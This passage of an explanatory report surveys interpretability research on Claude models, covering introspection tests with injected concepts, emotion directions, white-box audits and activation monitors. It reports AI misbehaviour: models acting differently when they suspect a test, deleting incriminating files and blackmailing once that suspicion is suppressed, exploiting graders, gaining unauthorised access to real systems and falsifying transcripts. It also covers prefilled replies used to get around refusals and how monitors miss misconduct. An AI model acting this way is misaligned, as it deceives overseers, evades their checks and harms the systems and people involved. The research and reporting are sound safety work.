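Moskvoretskii and colleagues also studied when these vectors form. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The "evil" vector soon reached full strength, but the humour vector barely worked even by the end. Vectors from very early versions could still steer the finished assistant. The researchers say this supports the view that later training brings out one of the many characters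 a model can already imitate. Claude's character may have the same origin, but testing that would require intermediate versions of Claude.

### Can Claude report what is in its activations?

Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly described how it does addition, which shows that a self-report can be wrong, but not that every self-report is. Asking Claude about its thoughts doesn't help much to check a report, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so it could produce a convincing description whether or not it was accurate.

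*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests Claude's introspection by putting a known concept into its activations and then asking Claude about it. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded the activations just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer injects the concept. Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection started just before that question and continued while Claude answered. In one example, the vector was the difference between activations for text in capital letters and for ordinary text, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

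Lindsey sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- That dependence must run inside the model. A model that notices it keeps writing about bread, and concludes that bread is on its mind, does not qualify.
- The model must have registered something about the state before describing it. Suppose an injection simply makes "love" the likeliest next word. The sentence "I am thinking about love" would then be true, but nothing in the model need have recognised the state.

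The study has only indirect evidence for the last condition. The yes-or-no question is meant to provide it, since an urge to say "bread" does not by itself lead to the answer "yes". For the same reason, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers and accepted only those that were coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept.

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the newest of the nine production models in the study, performed best. They met this standard in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Among the other models, more capable ones did not clearly do better.

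Several controls make the 20% success rate more impressive than it sounds. With no injection, none of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials. An injection might make a model more inclined to say "yes" to anything, so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The number of "yes" answers did not rise. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and Claude then reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials. Claude might also have reported a thought just to have an excuse to mention the concept, so another version of the experiment invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still reported a thought in 18% of trials.

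But the wording of the question mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

Another experiment in the study tested whether Claude can recognise words it did not intend to say. People who use Claude through its programming interface can write the beginning of its reply themselves, and some do this to get around its refusals. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, filled in an unrelated word such as "bread" as its reply, and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the earlier sentence, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes invented a reason for saying it. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect. Claude's answer therefore depends partly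 on activations from before the word appeared, not only on rereading the conversation. The effect was strongest at a layer just past the middle of the model, where the first experiment had not worked well, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

Lindsey lists serious limitations. Each experiment used only one or a few prompts, the vectors may carry meanings other than the intended ones, and nobody injects concepts into Claude in ordinary use.

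### Detecting something without knowing what

Outside researchers have repeated the test on open-weight models. The largest replication, Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), used 821 concepts and tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 32%, and neither model ever reported one when there was no injection.

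The models were much worse at naming the concept, getting it right at most 14% of the time. Three-quarters of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but they weren't.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that correct names have another source. A vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not the model has recognised anything. Two further experiments support this. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it still reported an injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been at the middle or later layers. Correct names also tended to come later in the answer than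 wrong ones, as if the vector gradually pushed the model away from "apple". The researchers compare this to an influential 1977 account of human introspection, in which people confidently make up reasons for their own behaviour.

This fits the Claude results better than it might seem, because Lindsey had also written that the interesting part was noticing the injection, and that a steered model would unsurprisingly go on to name the concept. But it changes how the 20% should be read, as good evidence that Claude can sometimes detect a disturbance and much weaker evidence that it can tell what it is "thinking" about.

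In some models, even the apparent detection of injected thoughts could be an artefact. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small open-weight models, an injection made "yes" more likely by the same amount for a control question as for a question about injected thoughts, so a general bias explained the whole effect. The paper allows that a much larger model such as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem. Lederman and Mahowald found a subtler bias in Qwen. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of answers. It reported its own injections at a higher rate than that, so the bias did not explain all of those reports.

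*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a better test, in which saying "yes" doesn't raise a model's score. Models had to identify which of ten positions in a text a concept had been injected at. All three models did better than the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers wrote the concept's name into the text instead of injecting the concept, so the models were not just looking for an odd word.

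*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that information about the concept also survives. The experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, stopped steering before the model answered, and traces of the earlier injection still distinguished the right concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace can persist and affect the answer without the model recognising it. Neither side's experiments rule out the other's explanation.

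Lindsey also worked on a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which traces detection to many MLP features working together, not to a single direction that favours "yes". The ability comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey found the same with Claude, whose versions from before this training too often reported injections when there were none. Lindsey's remark in Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* that the ability "emerged without training" still holds in that nobody trained Claude on this task.

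### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude sometimes writes that it is happy to help or sorry about a mistake. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which announced a study by Sofroniew and colleagues, suggests that this could be more than polite phrasing. Training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like qualities, so the model may develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

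Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, sets out how the researchers looked for this machinery. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 205,000 short stories, 12 for every pairing of 171 emotions with 100 topics, and each story had to show a character feeling the chosen emotion. The prompt banned the name of the emotion and its direct synonyms. For each emotion e, the researchers computed

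v_e = P(m_e − m_other)

where m_e is the average activation over that emotion's stories, leaving out the opening 50 or so tokens of each, and m_other is the average over the stories for the other emotions. P removes the directions that account for half the variance in neutral conversations, because those presumably have little to do with emotion.

According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), related emotions have similar directions, and the directions differ mainly along two dimensions, roughly valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Psychologists have long used the same two dimensions to describe human emotions. The model also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from that of the other person in the conversation.

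The structure of the directions doesn't show whether they affect the model, so the researchers tested this by steering with them. Steering changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved in tests, including its rates of blackmail and sycophancy. A direction's effect is hard to predict from its label, as the two desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5 showed.

Barenholtz doubts that finding the directions reveals much about the model. Banning the word "grief" from a story does not remove the vocabulary that usually comes with grief, such as funerals and empty chairs. To test how much vocabulary alone could explain, Barenholtz used static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it usually appears near. Averaging these over a story ignores word order and context. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709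 stories covering 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated from the same prompt with a Qwen model.

The static vectors identified the right emotion in 41–51% of the stories on new topics, compared with about 8% by guessing. Even directions computed only from the names of the emotions were right 28–33% of the time. The result also held for comments written by people, after Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym. So being able to read emotions from a model's activations, even for stories that never name them, does not show that the model has a concept of grief beyond the words that go with it.

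Barenholtz accepts that the objection does not apply to the steering experiments, because averaged word vectors have no behaviour to change. The objection also does not address another Anthropic test, which varied a single quantity in a scenario while keeping the wording almost the same. The case for emotion concepts in Claude therefore rests mainly on these two kinds of evidence.

### Is anything felt?

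Sofroniew and colleagues call these representations functional emotions and say that the term does not imply subjective experience. "Functional" means that a representation does some of what an emotion does, by tracking an emotional situation and affecting what the model does next. The experiments do not measure whether the model feels anything.

There is good reason not to assume that Claude feels these emotions. The emotion directions came from stories about invented characters, and they overlap with the directions for the current speaker's emotions. Representing a character's despair helps a model write a better story, and the same representation could shape Claude's own replies without Claude feeling despair, much as an actor can use knowledge of grief to play a grieving widow. *Functional Emotion Without Character* therefore describes the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not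 of complete emotions. People who think consciousness requires a biological brain can raise the same objection here as they could to the J-space findings.

Functionalists take the opposite view, that a mental state is whatever plays the right role. For them, an internal state that responds to a threat and makes drastic action more likely already has some of the features that define fear. Claude's states may lack others, such as a link to a body, but functionalists can treat the resemblance to fear as a matter of degree. The introspection results bear on higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, on these theories, introspective access might be enough for experience, and so for a claim to moral consideration. They don't say whether detecting an injection without identifying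 its content would count as the right kind of access.

Lindsey separates two meanings of "consciousness". The introspection experiments are arguably evidence of access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and report. Anthropic later claimed that the contents of the J-space are available in this way. The experiments do not bear directly on phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, and Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about it. People who disagree about whether Claude is conscious can accept all the same measurements. They differ mostly in their theory of mind, so further steering experiments are unlikely to settle the dispute.

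Neuroscientists are interested for a different reason. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* suggests that finding out why Claude displays something like emotion could help explain what emotions do for people. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations reveal anything about those in brains, but sees value in practising on a system whose every component can be inspected.

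### What this means for someone using Claude

None of these studies tested Anthropic's newest models. The work on traits used other companies' models, the introspection study included nothing newer than Opus 4.1, and the emotion study examined Sonnet 4.5. The general findings may well apply to newer models, but the numbers probably won't, because introspection varied widely even among the nine Claude models that Lindsey compared.

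When a customer asks Claude why it gave some advice, the answer may be partly accurate, but the customer can't tell which part. The researchers got the 20% success rate with the best settings they could find, on a question with a known answer. Explaining a decision is much harder than noticing a disturbance. If later models get better at introspection, their explanations could become more useful, but Lindsey warns that the models could also become better at misreporting their internal states. Interpretability researchers might then have to build something like lie detectors.

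Claude's denials are weak evidence too. A model that says it cannot observe its own thoughts may be describing itself accurately, or it may be repeating what it was trained to say. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in the introspection exercises, and versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better. Macar and colleagues found that removing the directions associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%.

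## How is interpretability used when Anthropic releases a model or explains its misbehaviour?

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in many staged situations to see whether it will lie, sabotage work or help with a crime. These black-box tests record only what the model does. If Claude can tell that a situation is staged and behaves better for that reason, the results will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic could ask Claude whether it noticed, but Claude's reports about itself are only partly accurate. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* compares relying on these reports to relying on students to tell the exam supervisor that they are cheating.

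In September 2025, Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. To the company's knowledge, nobody had done this before with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The study takes up about 25 pages of the system card. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind named it among the case studies that had influenced his view of what the field should do, in a December 2025 talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

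### What training changed inside Sonnet 4.5

As training went on, Sonnet 4.5 said more often that it was being tested, and it rarely did anything harmful when it said so. Researchers can discard those responses and study the rest, but this works only if the model always mentions its suspicions. The team wanted to know whether unspoken suspicion also affected the model's behaviour.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version of the model from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the autoencoder also worked on other versions. Then they compared an early post-training version with the final model and looked for the features whose average activity had risen most. On the tests for misbehaviour, the top ten included features they labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated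 text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

One set of tests used honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. The researchers measured the features only on the honeypot prompts, so the increase could not be a by-product of Claude writing that it was in a test. The features barely changed on ordinary documents. Features for harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters became less active on the honeypots, which suggests that Claude's behaviour had also improved for better reasons.

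A second method compares the scores that two models give to each possible next token. For every token, the researchers calculated

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

where "new" is the score from Sonnet 4.5, "old" is the score from an earlier version or from Claude Sonnet 4, and α sets how far to exaggerate the difference. If the old model gives a word a score of 1 and the new one gives it 2, then α = 1 produces a score of 3. Text written with the amplified scores mentioned tests more often and earlier. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 analysed a business decision without remarking on the set-up, while the amplified version said that the scenario appeared designed to pressure it. The information was apparently already in Sonnet 4.5's scores, but not strongly enough to reach the page.

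The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Sonnet 4.5 was not unusually good at recognising evaluations when asked to. Anthropic concluded that Claude could probably recognise tests early in post-training, and that later training made this recognition more prominent.

### Suppressing the suspicion

To find out whether the recognition affected behaviour, the researchers chose 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were autoencoder features, including the four whose activity had grown. The other four came from subtracting the activations for one short text from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". The researchers then steered the model against one direction at a time, at every token, and reran the tests.

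| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 normally mentioned a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | from 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made Claude mention tests much less often. Steering too strongly can damage a model, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random features at the same strength. The random features reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misaligned actions, so general damage probably doesn't explain the 8–9%.

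In one honeypot, Claude had a chance, before an inspection, to delete files that would incriminate it. It normally refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. After the researchers suppressed Claude's internal representation of being in a test, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing the decision. This suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested had contributed to the refusal, although Anthropic acknowledges that the suppression may simply have made Claude reason less well.

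The share of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 that came from recognising tests depends heavily on the test. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11% of the honeypots, so in the worst case suppression removed most of Sonnet 4.5's advantage. The remaining gap is two or three responses out of 100, which could easily be chance. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, so nearly all of the improvement remained. The worst case comes from the most damaging of 14 directions, most of which had a smaller effect or none.

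The researchers got similar results in 50 longer audits, in which another model plays out a scenario with Claude over many turns. In one, Claude managed a mining operation, and it normally recognised the scenario as a test and declined to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production after learning that contaminated water had poisoned 47 people. Suppression mostly made Claude go along with harmful instructions, and the researchers did not see it pursue goals of its own. No setting made Claude behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

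Because steering is an artificial intervention, the researchers also checked whether the four features that had grown mattered without it. They used the earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned tests so often that too few other responses were left to study. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted which ones would be misaligned only slightly better than chance, so unspoken suspicion seems to be one influence among many. The directions may also represent more than suspicion, and Anthropic could not rule out that suppressing one of them also removes some ethical caution.

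Later evidence from a different method supports the same conclusion. When Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the same model occasionally attempted blackmail, which it had not done before. Mowshowitz reached a similar judgement in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* from the model's behaviour alone. He wrote that recognising tests could explain much of the improvement, but probably not most of it, because the model also did better in situations that looked exactly like ordinary use.

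Anthropic chose the protections for Sonnet 4.5's release on the basis of tests of what the model could do in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and AI research, not on the basis of the white-box study. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which get stricter as models become more capable of causing harm. Sonnet 4.5 had outperformed Opus 4.1 on many of the tests, so Anthropic gave it the same level of protection, level 3. The white-box results concerned how far to trust the alignment tests, which Anthropic warned might lead it to underrate the risk of damaging actions in real use. It proposed repeating similar white-box experiments to check the quality of its tests.

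### From one study to a regular measurement

For Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, Anthropic again suppressed representations of evaluation awareness. It also used feature activations to investigate a new problem, in which the model sometimes left out concerning information, including information about Anthropic.

Both uses required researchers to decide which features to examine. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was more open-ended because the team had natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being evaluated, although it had not said so. The descriptions also helped them diagnose other safety-relevant behaviours.

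Because the method often invents details, the team checked these findings with other interpretability techniques and by changing the prompts. In one such check, they rewrote eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and the signs of suspicion never increased. This supports the idea that the descriptions reflect something real, but the descriptions can't establish that a suspicion changed Claude's answer. To test that, researchers still have to intervene, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

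The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has its own section on Anthropic's white-box analyses. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that section, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to identify the features that mattered most for a given action. The usual form of this calculation is

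contribution of feature i ≈ f_i × ∂y/∂f_i

where f_i is how active the feature is and y is a measure of the action, such as the score of the token that begins it. If a feature has an activity of 2, and each small increase in it raises y by half as much, its estimated contribution is 1. One backward pass through the model gives the estimate for every feature at once, so researchers can sort through thousands of features and save the slower steering experiments for a few. The estimate assumes that the effect of a small change can be scaled up, which is often wrong when features interact. The features in the Mythos Preview analysis had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

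By the summer, Anthropic was reporting hidden awareness of being evaluated as a normal property of its models. It wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned evaluations significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appeared largely to distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic described the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

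Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to a detailed review on the company blog of Digital Applied (2026), the card describes a related kind of awareness. In coding exercises where a model could easily cheat, about 24% of training episodes contained signs that Claude knew a grader would score its work, and in 6% Claude was actively trying to exploit this. Claude almost never wrote any of this down. The awareness reportedly led Claude to present its work differently, for example with added hedges and displays of transparency, but did not change the code. This is less alarming than cheating, but it matters to anyone who judges a model by how honest it sounds.

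For its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used readings of the models' internals to score whether awareness of being tested affected their behaviour (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect Claude's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

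These percentages are easier to compare across models than a collection of case studies, but they leave out the most useful number. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in either size or direction. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose Claude misbehaves in 1% of the transcripts where it acts on a suspicion and in 5% of the others. With 43% of transcripts in the first group, the audit would find a rate of

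0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 5% ≈ 3.3%

In real use, where Claude has less reason to suspect a test, the rate could be close to 5%. If Claude instead takes more risks in tests because it thinks nothing is real, the audit will exaggerate the danger. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments gave a direct but rough estimate of the effect of test awareness by suppressing that awareness and counting how often the model misbehaved.

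In its constitution for Claude, a statement of how Claude should act, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed". cheema calls this evaluation invariance and considers it the better goal, because recognising a test would not change how such a model behaves.

It is hard to say how much such figures influence a release. Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk for Mythos 5.2 at "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. But he complained that Anthropic's risk ratings in general ultimately rest on intuition once the data is in, and that for biological risks nobody had said what result would have been too high. The same question applies to the 43%. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August because of its models' behaviour, not because of anything it had read in their activations.

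### Explaining the 2026 incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were connected to the internet because of a configuration error in an outside company's test environment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In all of these tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that the testers could measure their full abilities.

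Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's testing had already found both tendencies, which it described in earlier system cards, but had not led it to expect these consequences. Anthropic said it was still analysing the incidents in depth and planned to work with METR on an independent review.

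Lindsey reports that the interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating both sets of incidents. He writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation drove the decision. In a possible case of motivated reasoning, for example, a model writes that an action is allowed and then takes it. The text alone can't show whether the model believed this or was justifying a choice it had already made. Claude's incorrect account of how it added 36 and 59 was harmless, but it also shows that a model's explanation can differ from the process it used.

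A model's activations depend only on its parameters and the text it is processing, so Anthropic can recompute them when investigating an incident by running the same model on the saved transcript. It can then remove a direction from the activations and see whether the model still makes the same decision. This works only if the transcript is complete and the model is still available.

Neither condition fully held after a more serious incident at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had to rely mostly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It also could not query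 the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51.

Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had read it, though he accepts that this was partly because the tools are still at an early stage. Another, simpler failure was that OpenAI's current monitor of written reasoning was not running. OpenAI believes it would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

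### Monitoring models while they work

Stopping such actions would be better than explaining them afterwards. A monitor that reads activations could in principle stop them, even when the model writes nothing suspicious. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which raises an alarm when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, whereas a natural language autoencoder has to generate a whole description of each activation.

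Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes of this kind for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and say the probes can detect it in real time and at scale. This is encouraging evidence that the approach can work, though a probe for one well-defined kind of cheating may be much easier to build than one for bad intentions in general.

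Serious misbehaviour is rare, which makes the task harder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one session in 10,000 involves it, and that a monitor catches 90% of these sessions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million sessions, the monitor would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A company could pass the flagged sessions to a slower, more accurate check, which would make the alarms manageable but would not recover the ten cases the monitor missed. Developers also have to be careful about training a model to lower the monitor's score, because the model may learn to avoid detection while still misbehaving.

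It is less clear how far Anthropic uses activation-based monitors for misalignment in its products. Lindsey says misaligned behaviour needs to be caught as it happens, both in training and after release, and that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring. The need for improvement and evaluation suggests that the team does not yet consider its monitors dependable.

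The known limits of the J-lens and natural language autoencoders are good reasons for this caution. Investigators can use both methods to find leads, but they can't yet use either to certify that a session was safe.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

These uses now shape the team's research. According to Lindsey's account of its priorities, published on 3 December 2026, the team favours work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of detail. A full explanation of neural networks is no longer its main aim.

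One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how models reach their answers. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, black-box monitoring will miss more of it.

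Another reason is that the incidents created demand for investigations whose results people outside the field can understand. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who could see what a model had learned might notice these problems before release.

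Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues say they have moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They now try to solve problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) turns out well. They choose those where their skills give them an advantage, and they measure progress by experiment.

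In practice this means working on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal. The Sonnet 4.5 study shows their appeal, since making the model stop treating a scenario as a test and counting its misaligned actions has a clearer endpoint than trying to understand evaluation awareness. DeepMind became disappointed with sparse autoencoders after a simple probe outperformed them on one such task, detecting harmful requests. The team also thought that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models acting over many steps in complicated environments.

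The DeepMind team's reasons were largely the shortcomings of its own methods, while Lindsey emphasises new problems that Anthropic needs solved. Both teams still do basic research. Anthropic's includes the science of how models think and generalise, and its practical tools grew out of the older programme. For instance, the Sonnet 4.5 audit relied on the same kind of dictionary that Anthropic had first built to find out whether a small model's activations could be understood.

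### The case for the older programme

Elhage and colleagues made the original argument in 2021 that large models keep surprising their developers, and that reverse-engineering might offer a systematic way to explain known problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models that do not exist yet. testingthewaters (2026) returns to this argument in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* and stresses that a model can behave in new ways in situations unlike its training data. Unlike reverse-engineering, a proxy task has to start from a problem that somebody has already noticed.

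Recent work at Goodfire may also make the older goal look easier to reach. Besides Cammarata's claim that most neurons are already understandable, testingthewaters cites a Goodfire result on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92% of the neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. If this holds widely, an explanation of any one answer could leave out most of the network. But testingthewaters notes that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' unpublished architectures.

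According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

There are strong practical objections. Attribution graphs failed to explain most of the prompts researchers tried, and finding every feature in a model could take more computing power than training it. Companies also replace models quickly. About 13 months passed between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5.2, so a complete explanation of one model could easily arrive after its successor was released. The explanation would still be valuable if most of it applied to the next model, but nobody has shown how much would.

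The strongest reason to continue is that a decision to release a model depends on what the model will not do. Targeted methods are good at confirming a particular suspicion, as the Sonnet 4.5 study did, but much worse at showing that there is nothing else to find. In the same audit, Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training, but warned that these experiments were "far from airtight". Better monitors and proxy tasks can make such a search more thorough, but researchers would need a far more complete account of the model before they could treat finding nothing as strong evidence of safety.

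## What does Anthropic withhold about the models it sells, and why?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring project run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, provides the most complete public list of what Anthropic withholds. A foundation model is a large model, such as Claude, that people can adapt to many uses. The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies and examines the Claude 4 models, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

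### How the Index scores a company

The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model, and each "yes" earns one point. Thirty-four of the questions concern how the company built the model, including its data, computing power, workers and costs. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

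*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a company a point only if it discloses a set level of detail. For the amount of training data, the company must state the size of each type of data to at least one significant figure, such as 3 trillion tokens of text. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and could correct them or supply more information, which raised the average total by almost ten points.

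The points measure disclosure, not good conduct. Anthropic earned one for acknowledging that it does not add a watermark to Claude's text that would let software identify it. It earned another for making clear that its promise not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith does not cover people who test the model's behaviour.

Partial answers usually get no points. Anthropic disclosed Claude 4's input and output types but not its size, components or architecture, so it got no point for "basic model properties". Anthropic objected that it should either get the point or have the question split into parts. The complaint is fair, but splitting the question would still have shown that the size and architecture were missing.

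### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude 4

| Subject | Points available | Anthropic | Average of 13 companies | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company built the model | 34 | 3 | 9.2 | 34 |
| The model and its release | 30 | 17 | 13.8 | 28 |
| Use after release | 36 | 26 | 17.8 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 40.7 | 95 |

Anthropic's three points for how it built Claude 4 were for naming its methods of acquiring data, for explaining how website owners can block its web crawler, and for telling users how it may train on their conversations. According to Stanford CRFM, the information it did not disclose included:

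- **Data:** the main public, licensed, human-written and synthetic sources; what it pays for licensed data and to the people who write or label data; the total amount; and the mix of languages and subjects.
- **Computing:** how much it used, on which chips and for how long, and the energy, carbon emissions and water involved.
- **Development:** the full list of training stages and the aim of each, the training code, the cost, and how it organises its staff.
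- **The model:** its size, architecture and weights (another word for parameters), the computing it needs to answer a query, and the numerical precision at which Anthropic runs it for customers.
- **Use:** the number of queries and users, the split between consumers and businesses, and the largest customers and government contracts.

Anthropic was much more open about testing. It published how its models did on standard coding tests and on tests for a wide range of risks, including some unflattering results. In one staged test, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Only four of the 13 companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked.

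Anthropic was also fairly open about some kinds of use. It published data on the tasks people give Claude and the countries they live in, and Wan and colleagues call it a leader in this area. It also reported banning 690,000 accounts and reversing about 1,000 bans after 35,000 appeals. Customers could therefore learn a lot about how Claude 4 behaved and how people used it, but very little about how Anthropic had made it.

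### Is Anthropic more secretive than other companies?

Anthropic ranked fourth with a score of 46. (One sentence in the paper gives 43, but the individual scores add up to 46.) It had scored 51 in 2024, but the researchers had since made many questions stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, so the drop is not proof that the company became more secretive. The average score fell much further, from 58 to about 41, although the set of companies had also changed.

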